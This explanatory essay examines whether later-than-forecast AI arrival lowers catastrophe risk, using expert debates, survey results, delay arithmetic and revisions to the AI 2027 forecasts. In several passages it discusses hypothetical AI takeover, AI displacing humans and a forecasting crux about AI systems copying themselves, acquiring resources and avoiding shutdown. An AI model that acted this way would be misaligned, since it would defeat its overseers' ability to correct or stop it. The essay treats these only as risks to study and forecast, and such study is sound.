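# Whether later-than-forecast AI arrival lowers catastrophe risk

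## What is the argument from late arrival to low risk?

The argument from late arrival is one of the more common reasons for thinking that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will not cause a catastrophe. Transformative technologies tend to arrive later than their promoters promise, and AI probably will too, so people conclude that the danger is small. Disputes about when AI will arrive have been part of the debate over AI risk for years. Luke Muehlhauser, who collected replies to sceptics on his website, tagged his answers to the economist Alex Tabarrok and the AI researchers Jeff Hawkins and Yann LeCun "timelines".

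The AI in question is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions vary in how much they require. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the introduction to a set of interviews with people who warn about AI, calls AGI a slippery concept and describes it as technology that can do whatever humans can do, and better. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reports a survey of leading AI scientists about "high-level machine intelligence", which only has to match a typical human in most professions. AI would meet that lower standard sooner, so people who agree about what existing machines can do can still disagree about whether AGI is late.

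Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in practically every field. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and it could be slow or very fast. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and colleagues (2014) wrote that an "explosive transition" was possible, in which machines of superhuman intelligence keep improving their own design.

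An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most people who fear one from AI fear a failure of alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. In Quanta Magazine's interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), the Berkeley computer scientist Russell discusses AI "provably aligned" with human values. In a passage that a Manchester University page reproduces, he borrows an example from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom in which someone tells an extremely capable machine to make paperclips, and it turns the planet into a junkyard of paperclips.

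In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. A careful timeline is easy to misread because it spreads its probability over many years. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has an ending in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) remarked in November that 2027 was about six weeks away. He also noted that the scenario's authors considered 2027 only the single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates they thought equally likely to prove too early or too late, were somewhat later.

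Arrival means that AI with the relevant capability exists somewhere, perhaps in one company's data centre. Diffusion means that firms, governments and households have adopted it. People who complain that AI is behind schedule often don't say which they mean. The distinction matters because a superintelligence could be dangerous before anyone has adopted it.

### From late to safe

Set out in steps, the argument looks like this:

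1. Transformative technologies usually arrive later than people promise.
2. AGI would be a transformative technology.
3. So AGI will probably arrive later than people now forecast.
4. So an AI catastrophe is unlikely.

The first three lines make a respectable inductive argument, though the generalisation has exceptions. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, tell the story as a warning against betting that scientists will fail.

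Whether AI arrives late also depends on which forecasts are used. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Obsolete that experts long expected AGI to be many decades away and now mostly expect it within a few years to 20 years. Most of the people interviewed alongside her had pushed their own dates back slightly in the previous year. AGI in 2040 would be later than the boldest forecasts of 2025 predicted, but sooner than experts expected a generation before.

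Even if line 3 is true, line 4 does not follow, because line 3 is about when AGI comes and line 4 is about what happens when it does. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, has put the chance that AI extinguishes humanity at between one in five and one in three, and Pinker observes that he attached no date to that estimate. If AGI comes in 2045 instead of 2030, Alexander may have good reason to revise his estimate, but only if he has some further belief connecting the later date to safety.

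People do sometimes infer low risk from late arrival without stating any such belief. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. By Dafoe and Russell's account, 67.5 percent answered "more than 25 years", which Etzioni called "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and he inferred that few experts saw a threat to humanity. He had not asked them about a threat, and Russell, who was worried, had himself answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom had asked about the danger in an earlier survey, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Dafoe and Russell were arguing against Etzioni, but he did not defend the inference in his published response. He apologised for a personal remark about Bostrom, wrote that "time will tell", and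 stressed the value of data.

### What could connect lateness to safety

There are at least four beliefs that could do the work, and they are quite different from one another.

The most natural reason to think late arrival lowers risk is that it gives people time to prepare. Those who fear AI most tend to accept some version of this. "Thank God we have more time," the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish told Obsolete. But extra time lowers the risk only if researchers, companies and governments use it to reduce the danger faster than other developments increase it.

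Another version of the argument is that AGI may never arrive, since it has repeatedly failed to appear when forecast. This requires the missed dates to be evidence that AGI is out of reach, not just harder to build than forecasters supposed.

Another possibility is that whatever delays AI also makes it less dangerous. Unsolved engineering problems or cautious customers might leave the eventual systems weaker or slow their spread. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue something close to this in *AI as Normal Technology*. For this to lower risk, the obstacle would have to keep limiting AI after it arrives, which it wouldn't if a single discovery removed it.

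The last candidate is that people who got the dates wrong shouldn't be believed about the danger. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said in August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the AI critic Gary Marcus approvingly quotes Casey Mock's verdict that almost all of this community's predictions have failed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) extends the charge to a long line of predicted technological catastrophes that never happened, including nuclear war, overpopulation and resource depletion, but concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs its own assessment. That concession is important because wrong dates discredit a warning about danger only to the extent that both came from the same reasoning or the same bad judgement.

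Bostrom tried from the start to separate how dangerous AI would be from when it would arrive. Dafoe and Russell quote him as writing that it was "no part of the argument" of his book *Superintelligence* that a breakthrough was near. Late arrival counts more against people who warned of catastrophe by a particular year.

These beliefs are hard to combine into one argument for low risk. Someone who dismisses the warnings because the dates were wrong has little reason to spend the extra years preparing, and if enough people think that way, the extra years do less good. Someone who thinks AGI will never come sees no reason to prepare at all. Evidence for one belief may not support the others, so it matters which one a person relies on when they argue that late arrival means low risk.

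### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known exchange on the subject is between Russell and Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng thought dangerous AI was very far off, which is different from saying it would arrive later than forecast. But concluding that there is no need to worry because it is far off leaves the same gap in the reasoning as concluding that it is safe because it is late.

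Ng gave the fullest version in an interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, which Hallie Siegel (2015) listed on Robohub on 27 February 2015. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil, for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Centuries from now, people in a crowded colony there might be dying of pollution, and a critic might ask how he could fail to care, but he did not think work on the problem today would be productive. AI that turned evil might be hundreds or thousands of years away, which was so far off that he said, "I don't know how to productively work on that."

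He kept using the comparison. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told a San Francisco conference on 9 March 2016, according to Stacey Higginbotham (2016) in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. He added that he did not object to committees studying the question but did not want to sit on one. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported the line again.

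Ng never relied only on the claim that the danger was far off. In Caleb Garling's interview *Google Brain's Co-inventor Tells Why He's Building Chinese Neural Networks* (2015), published some weeks before the Mars remark, he objected that software can become more intelligent without coming any closer to sentience. This objection does not address the alignment worry, since Bostrom's paperclip machine needs no sentience. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, his answer on Quora, Ng complained that the fear was already leading policymakers to misallocate resources "to address a phantom" while job losses went neglected.

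Russell answered him by name in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article based on his book *Human Compatible*. He argued that when to start worrying about a serious problem depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will strike. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people would start work at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long the work would take.

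Russell also thought the Mars comparison was misleading. Worrying about crowding on Mars seems absurd partly because nobody is trying to send billions of people there, but companies and governments are already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thought a better analogy was a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

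Russell's other well-known example predates Ng's remark, so it cannot have begun as a reply to it. On 6 May 2014, almost ten months before the Robohub listing, the University of Cambridge (2014) drew attention to an article Russell had written with Hawking and two other physicists. In it, Hawking and colleagues imagine a superior alien civilisation sending word that it will arrive in a few decades, and ask whether humanity would answer "OK, call us when you get here". In Russell's later version in *Human Compatible*, according to Time's profile *Stuart Russell*, the aliens give 30 to 50 years' notice by email and get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office.

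Russell is plainly right about distance. If the danger arrives in year *A* and preparation takes *L* years, work has to begin by *A* − *L*. The asteroid arrives in 2069. If deflecting it takes 30 years, work can wait until 2039, but if it takes 60, work had to start by 2009, ten years before Russell wrote. With AI both numbers are uncertain, so a large *A* alone doesn't show that work can wait. If astronomers move the predicted impact to 2079, the last safe starting date also becomes ten years later, but if everyone then starts ten years later, they gain no extra time to prepare.

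Ng also claimed that he could see no productive work to do, and the asteroid example does not refute this. Engineers in 2019 understood orbits and rockets, so an emergency project would have had something to build. If astronomers in 1850 had predicted an impact for 1970, people would have had good reason to be alarmed but could have done little except learn more physics. Which case AI resembled in 2015 depends on the state of the research at the time, which a thought experiment cannot establish.

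Russell does propose work that researchers could start on. He wants them to abandon what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective that humans have specified, and to rebuild the field on other foundations. That is definite enough to count against the claim that there was nothing to do. The only way to find out whether it would produce safe machines is to try it, and few people seem to have been in a hurry to do so. Air Mail's *The View from Here* describes Russell as having given his warning since the 1990s and adds, "No one much listened." Ng softened a little. In a later letter, *Existential risk I don't get it*, he still doubted that AI could cause extinction, but he felt obliged to keep an open mind and was asking people who disagreed with him to explain how it might.

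Etzioni later proposed getting round the difficulty by waiting for warning signs and starting work when they appear. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about his article, lists the signs, which he compared to canaries in a coal mine: fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and success at limited versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. Under this plan, nobody would have to work blind. But it is safe only if the gap between the first sign and the arrival of dangerous AI is longer than *L*, and nobody knows that either. Etzioni himself said that it would be too late by the time a machine passed the full Turing test. Air Mail remarked in passing that this moment seemed to have come already.

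## When is a risk delayed and when is it reduced?

People who say that a late arrival makes AI less dangerous may be referring to any of three probabilities. Risk by a date is the probability that an AI catastrophe happens before a stated year, such as 2050. Risk given arrival is the probability of catastrophe if the AI in question arrives in a given year. Eventual risk is the probability that an AI catastrophe ever happens. A delay can greatly lower the risk by 2050 without changing the eventual risk.

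People quote published estimates side by side, but the estimates are of different kinds of risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) collects several under one heading. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10 percent covers the 21st century, so it is a risk by a date. The 18 percent average from a 2014 survey of experts is a risk given arrival, because respondents estimated how likely human-level machines were to cause an existential catastrophe. Scott Alexander's range of one in five to one in three has no date, so it reads most naturally as an eventual risk. If everyone learned tomorrow that dangerous AI could not arrive before 2101, Ord's figure would have to fall to zero, while the other two could stay the same.

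### The arithmetic of a slip

Write *p*(*t*) for the probability that the AI arrives in year *t*, and *r*(*t*) for the risk given arrival in that year. Then:

eventual risk = Σ *p*(*t*) × *r*(*t*), summed over all years *t*

Risk by a date is the same sum, cut off at that date.

Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive at any time from the start of 2030 to the start of 2050, and *r* is 10 percent throughout. Each of the twenty years contributes 5 percent × 10 percent, or half a percentage point, so the risk by 2050 is 10 percent. This equals *r* because AI is certain to have arrived by then.

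If everything happens 15 years later, the window runs from 2045 to 2065. Only five of its twenty years fall before 2050, so the risk by 2050 drops to 2.5 percent. The eventual risk is still 10 percent because the other fifteen years come after 2050. Someone who looked only at the risk by 2050 would mistake this delay for a three-quarters reduction in risk.

The answer changes if *r* falls over time, perhaps because safety research makes steady progress. Suppose *r* is 10 percent in 2040 and falls by 0.2 percentage points a year. In the original window, *r* falls from 12 percent to 8 and averages 10, so the eventual risk and the risk by 2050 both start at 10 percent, as before. In the later window, *r* falls from 9 percent to 5 and averages 7, so the eventual risk falls to 7 percent. The risk by 2050 falls to about 2.1 percent.

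But *r* could also rise if the world became worse at handling AI over time. If it rose by 0.2 percentage points a year, the same slip would raise the eventual risk to 13 percent, while the risk by 2050 would still fall to about 2.9 percent.

| Risk given arrival | Risk by 2050, on time | Risk by 2050, 15 years late | Eventual risk, on time | Eventual risk, 15 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every year | 10% | 2.5% | 10% | 10% |
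| 10% in 2040, falling 0.2 points a year | 10% | 2.1% | 10% | 7% |
| 10% in 2040, rising 0.2 points a year | 10% | 2.9% | 10% | 13% |

The risk by 2050 falls by more than 70 percent in every row, so that figure is almost no help in telling a good delay from a bad one.

The general rule follows from the formula. A pure delay of *d* years makes every possible arrival *d* years later and changes nothing else. AI that would have come in year *t*, with risk *r*(*t*), comes in year *t* + *d*, with risk *r*(*t* + *d*). So the eventual risk changes by:

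Σ *p*(*t*) × [*r*(*t* + *d*) − *r*(*t*)]

This is negative only if *r* is lower, on average, *d* years later. If *r* is flat, every bracket is zero and the delay doesn't change the eventual risk. *r* doesn't have to fall every year. If it fell for a decade and then climbed back, a ten-year delay would help, but a longer one might not.

The formula assumes, among other simplifications, that catastrophe immediately follows AI's arrival. If catastrophe instead took ten years to develop, the risk by 2050 in the first example would be 5 percent if AI arrived on time and zero if it arrived 15 years late, though the eventual risk would be 10 percent in both cases. A pure delay does not change the probability that AI eventually arrives, but if a missed date makes it more likely that AI never arrives, the eventual risk falls.

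### State risks and step risks

The formula ties the danger from AI to a single event, its arrival, but many other dangers are not tied to one event. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays vulnerable. For example, every year without a defence against asteroids brings another small chance of an impact. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from passing through one event, such as the creation of superintelligence.

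The total danger from a state risk grows with the time people are exposed to it. If the chance of disaster is *s* each year, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks with every year added. Waiting to take a step risk doesn't make the step more dangerous, but it makes the step safer only if people are better prepared when they take it.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* treats risk as rising steeply when the first superintelligence appears and then leveling off, either because the catastrophe has happened or because an aligned superintelligence can remove the remaining dangers. If so, a delay gives *r* time to fall but also keeps humanity exposed for longer to the dangers that an aligned superintelligence would have removed.

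Suppose AI would have come in 2040 with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, but instead comes in 2055 with a 7 percent risk. Suppose other dangers add a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe in each year of the wait. The chance of surviving both the wait and AI's arrival is then 0.999<sup>15</sup> × 0.93, or about 91.6 percent. The total risk is 8.4 percent, so the delay still lowers it. If the other dangers came to a little over 0.2 percent a year, the delay would no longer reduce the total risk. Ord estimates that natural disasters add only about 0.0001 percent a year, so the stronger case for hurrying rests on the dangers of other new technologies, such as synthetic biology.

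AI may not be only a step risk. Companies and governments might run powerful systems for centuries without any of those systems making the world safe, and the danger would then recur every year, like the danger of nuclear war. A steady chance of 0.1 percent a year comes to about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. In that case, later arrival would postpone catastrophe without making it much less likely in the end. To lower the eventual risk, people would have to end the recurring danger, or at least keep reducing the annual chance.

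### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023 that provides the best evidence on how much of the disagreement about AI is about timing. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree try to state each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with outstanding records at short-range prediction) and two of them experts in relevant fields. All eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the institute's 2022 tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to give a figure above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy,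 the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited the public and political response to AI that spring, rather than anything the sceptics had told them.

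The estimates of 0.12 and 20 percent covered risk only up to a set date, and some of the sceptics plainly gave low estimates because of that date. One, under the alias Blake, thought people could probably build AI capable of producing extinction-level technology at some point, but probably not in the next 77 years. Another, James, expected to take a substantially different view of the 22nd century and beyond. A member of the sceptical group later wrote on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, that the group broadly agreed that the risks rise substantially over longer periods, and that even 0.1 to 1 percent was frighteningly high. The sceptics' low figure is therefore a poor reason not to worry about AI, since they were worried themselves.

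At a participant's suggestion, the researchers added a survey on a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Here the groups' estimates were much closer, at 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* lists the sceptics' 30 percent alongside superforecasters' estimate, from the 2022 tournament, of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100. A reader could easily mistake these for estimates of the same danger over different periods.

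The 2100 and thousand-year estimates cover different dangers. In the collaboration's question about 2100, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The thousand-year question also included extinction, but added AI halving the population or lowering well-being so far that the median country's life rating fell below 4 out of 10. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

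The survey broke down the wider set of outcomes by period, which lets readers roughly separate the effect of the changed definition from the effect of the extra time.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Wider set of bad outcomes, before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Wider set, 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Wider set, 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
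| Wider set, at any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30 percent because each is the median of a separate set of answers.)

Widening the definition while keeping the date at 2100 raises the sceptics' estimate from 0.12 percent to 7.6 percent, a factor of about 60. Keeping the wider definition and extending the period to a thousand years raises it from 7.6 percent to 30 percent, a factor of about four. The longer period adds more percentage points, about 22 compared with about 7 for the wider definition. By either measure, timing explains only part of the sceptics' low figure. Calculating how much it explains would require their estimate of extinction or permanent collapse over a thousand years, which the survey did not include.

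People might recover from most of the harm that sceptics expected before 2100. The sceptics' median estimates were 4 percent for humans using AI to make life wretched, as in a global surveillance state, and 2.5 percent for AI making life wretched without anyone intending it. They put the chance of losing half the population at 1 percent, and the chance of extinction by any single route at no more than 0.03 percent.

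The two groups also spread their risk over time differently. The concerned group put the risk at 35 percent before 2100 and added only about 4 percentage points for the nine centuries after it. A step risk follows this pattern because most of the danger is over once humanity is through the step. The sceptics' answers look more like a state risk, at roughly 0.1 percentage points a year until 2200 and much less after that.

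### Which arrival?

Both groups thought people would probably develop powerful AI by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined it as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic put the chance at 90 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 88 percent. So the sceptics' 0.12 percent risk estimate did not come from expecting powerful AI to arrive after 2100.

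The formula shows that timing matters little on this definition. Each group's estimated risk by 2100, divided by its probability of powerful AI by that date, gives a rough average *r* of about 0.13 percent for the sceptics and 23 percent for the concerned. Nearly all of their disagreement is about how dangerous powerful AI would be once it existed.

Another question produced very different answers. The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, which they defined as dominating people at least as thoroughly as people dominated other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". If this is the arrival that matters, the groups' medians are more than four centuries apart.

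The sceptics expected such a long interval between powerful AI and AI in charge because they thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that machines would acquire physical skills more slowly than mental ones. They also thought powerful AI might exist without being widely used, because it cost too much or people chose to hold it back. Their median forecast for that outcome by 2100 was about 20 percent, against 4 percent for the concerned group. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found the displacement dates hard to interpret, since an AI that people trusted and chose to obey might count as having displaced them. Some participants also thought displacement was not necessarily bad.

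A forecast of catastrophe can change because of how catastrophe is defined, even when the outlook has not changed. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65 to 55 percent after giving more weight to the possibility that AI could take over without causing extinction. Many people would call a permanent takeover an existential catastrophe, but the institute's definition included it only if humanity died out or collapsed almost completely.

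### What would count as good news

The participants and organisers also looked for near-term cruxes, questions due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. They came up with about 250 ideas. The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside controlled conditions.

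Even resolving that crux would narrow the disagreement only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and calculated how much closer the answer would bring each pair. For the median pair, the gap would shrink on average from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 percent. Most of the convergence would come from the case in which the testers found no such abilities. The median concerned participant's estimate would then fall from 25 percent to 22.8.

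Several quiet years would lower the risk estimate of someone who fears AI by roughly 2 points out of 25. Because the question was about risk by 2100, even part of that small drop may be risk delayed until after 2100.

The two groups had different ideas of good news, and the difference matches the distinction between delaying a risk and reducing it. In the examples Rosenberg and colleagues give, the good news for sceptics was slower AI. If corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level by 2030, the median sceptic would halve their estimate of the risk by 2100, from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. An enforced international pause of at least six months would lower the estimate to 0.09 percent. Many sceptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, and a slowdown would make them more confident that this would not happen before 2100.

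The concerned group's median risk estimate would drop from 25 percent to 2 percent if, by 2030, someone had found a solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work in principle. The sceptics' estimate would not change.

These figures may not measure only the effects of the events themselves. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants considered everything an event would reveal about the world of 2030, including its cause. A six-month pause might make AI safer, but it might also mean that something had frightened governments into it. Asking people for *r*(*t*) raises the same problem. Someone asked how dangerous AI would be in 2060 may give a lower figure because they imagine that people spent the extra decades being careful.

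The numbers deserve only modest trust. Each side had eleven people, whom the organisers chose because they disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues write that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. Shorter-term forecasts don't show which side to believe either. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 near-term questions from the 2022 tournament, it found that superforecasters and domain experts had done about equally well overall, and that both had underestimated AI progress.

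### What postponement is worth by itself

A delay that leaves the eventual risk at 10 percent can still be worth having. If AI kills everyone in 2055 instead of 2040, about eight billion people get up to fifteen more years of life, many older people live out their natural lives, and perhaps two billion more children are born. The delay has a downside if AI turns out well, because some people who die during the wait might have lived longer with the medicine AI made possible.

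How much the extra years matter depends on what one thinks a catastrophe would destroy. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* draws on longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most, and looks for the arrival date that minimises the total probability of catastrophe. Suppose humanity faces a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and would otherwise last a million years. A fifteen-year delay that left this risk unchanged would add a year and a half to humanity's existence on average, because it would help only in the one case in ten that ends in catastrophe. Cutting the risk to 9.99 percent would add about a hundred years.

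Economists commonly discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they occur, which makes postponing a catastrophe look much better. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a catastrophe fifteen years further off counts for about 64 percent as much, and at 1 percent a year for about 86 percent. Many philosophers object to caring less about people merely because they live later. Even if discounting is justified, it reduces how much a later catastrophe counts today without making one less likely.

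A stronger reason to welcome a delay is that people can still change their minds about AI they have not yet built. Suppose the 10 percent risk reflects ignorance about current methods, which have a one-in-five chance of leading to AI with a 50 percent risk of catastrophe and otherwise lead to AI with no risk. Suppose too that fifteen more years of research would give an even chance of finding out which is true. If companies would respond to bad news by switching to a safe alternative or building nothing, the eventual risk would fall from 10 percent to 5 percent. If they would go ahead anyway, it would stay at 10 percent.

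## Have the forecasts been missed, and does that discredit the warnings?

AI is late by some forecasts and early by others. People most often cite *AI 2027* as the failed forecast, but critics began calling it wrong more than a year before its central date. The forecast dates have since moved later and then earlier again.

### *AI 2027* and its changing dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. AI becomes a superhuman programmer in March 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues called this their best guess and said they were aiming for accuracy, so it is fair to judge the scenario on how accurate it proves.

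As Pinker noticed, "AI 2027" presented 2027 only as the single most likely year for AGI. When it was published, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, had a median forecast of 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland had one of 2031. (By AGI they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.) The most likely year can easily come before the median. Someone who gives 2027 a 20 percent chance, and spreads the other 80 percent thinly over the following decades, thinks 2027 is more likely than any other year but still expects it to pass without AGI.

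Progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario, and both men moved their dates back. In November Kokotajlo said his date was now around 2030, with lots of uncertainty. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, told readers they could rest more easily and welcomed Kokotajlo to his view that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade.

In December the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, released a new forecasting model, and in January news outlets reported its results as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said that Kokotajlo had rolled back his timeline for AI doom. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's article, put AI that can program autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034.

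The AI Futures Project argued in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that newspapers had compared two different kinds of estimate when they set 2034 beside 2027, an apparent slip of seven years. The 2027 date was a most likely year, while 2034 came from running the model with every input at its median. The model's website also showed Lifland's inputs by default, and reporters took the results for Kokotajlo's opinion. The project admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently, which made it easy to compare the wrong figures.

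From median to median, Kokotajlo's forecast slipped by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. Both slips look small compared with the two forecasters' previous shifts toward earlier dates, which appear in the AI Futures Project's own record.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
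| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The earliest entry is Lifland's rough estimate, based on a forecast Kokotajlo made on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Kokotajlo gave a 30 percent chance of human-level machines by 2040.

The forecasts soon moved earlier. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported new median dates for an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give it up. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount.

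In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that the trends they could measure had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. At that rate, the takeoff they placed in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

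The 65 percent figure is an average by category. The authors chose this method because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power; counting each prediction equally gives 75 percent. Both averages obscure a much bigger shortfall in how much AI was speeding up research, which drives the scenario's plot. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that on the authors' own estimate this speed-up had reached only 17 percent of what they had predicted. One of the graders replied that revenue at the leading AI companies had since overtaken the scenario.

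By August the assessment had improved. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace and calculated that at 75 percent the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They acknowledged that several predictions had been wrong. The Chinese government had not merged its country's AI projects, American companies had not secured their systems as well as the scenario supposed, and the survey chosen to measure public concern about AI had not moved. They were grading their own predictions, but they published them one by one so that others could check.

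### November 2026

Then a METR study seemed to show that the world was ahead of the scenario in one respect. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. The team estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

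The AI Futures Project responded by updating its forecasts again. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes Lifland as saying that, if METR's figures are right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland's median for a "superhuman AI researcher" moved from about 2030 to 2027. He and his colleagues gave between a 35 and 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they would not be proved wrong if a government stopped AI development next year.

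METR's estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the tasks had clear right answers, which real research often lacks. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

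Naam thinks the *AI 2027* scenario is still far ahead of reality. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he used figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research work. At an 80 percent success rate, the AI could handle tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure to account for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. *AI 2027* had overestimated the length of these tasks by a factor of more than 100.

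Some of that gap comes from the scenario's use of METR's scale, which is based on how long a generally skilled programmer takes to do a task. A specialist might do the same job up to ten times faster. As Naam acknowledges, the scenario included a warning that real work might look different. But even a tenfold correction leaves the scenario's forecast ten times too high.

METR and Naam could both be right, because AI that reliably does only short tasks could still speed up research a lot if researchers give it thousands of them. The scenario may have underestimated how quickly AI would be improving AI by November 2026, but it greatly overestimated how much work people could safely leave to a machine.

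### Forecasts that were too slow

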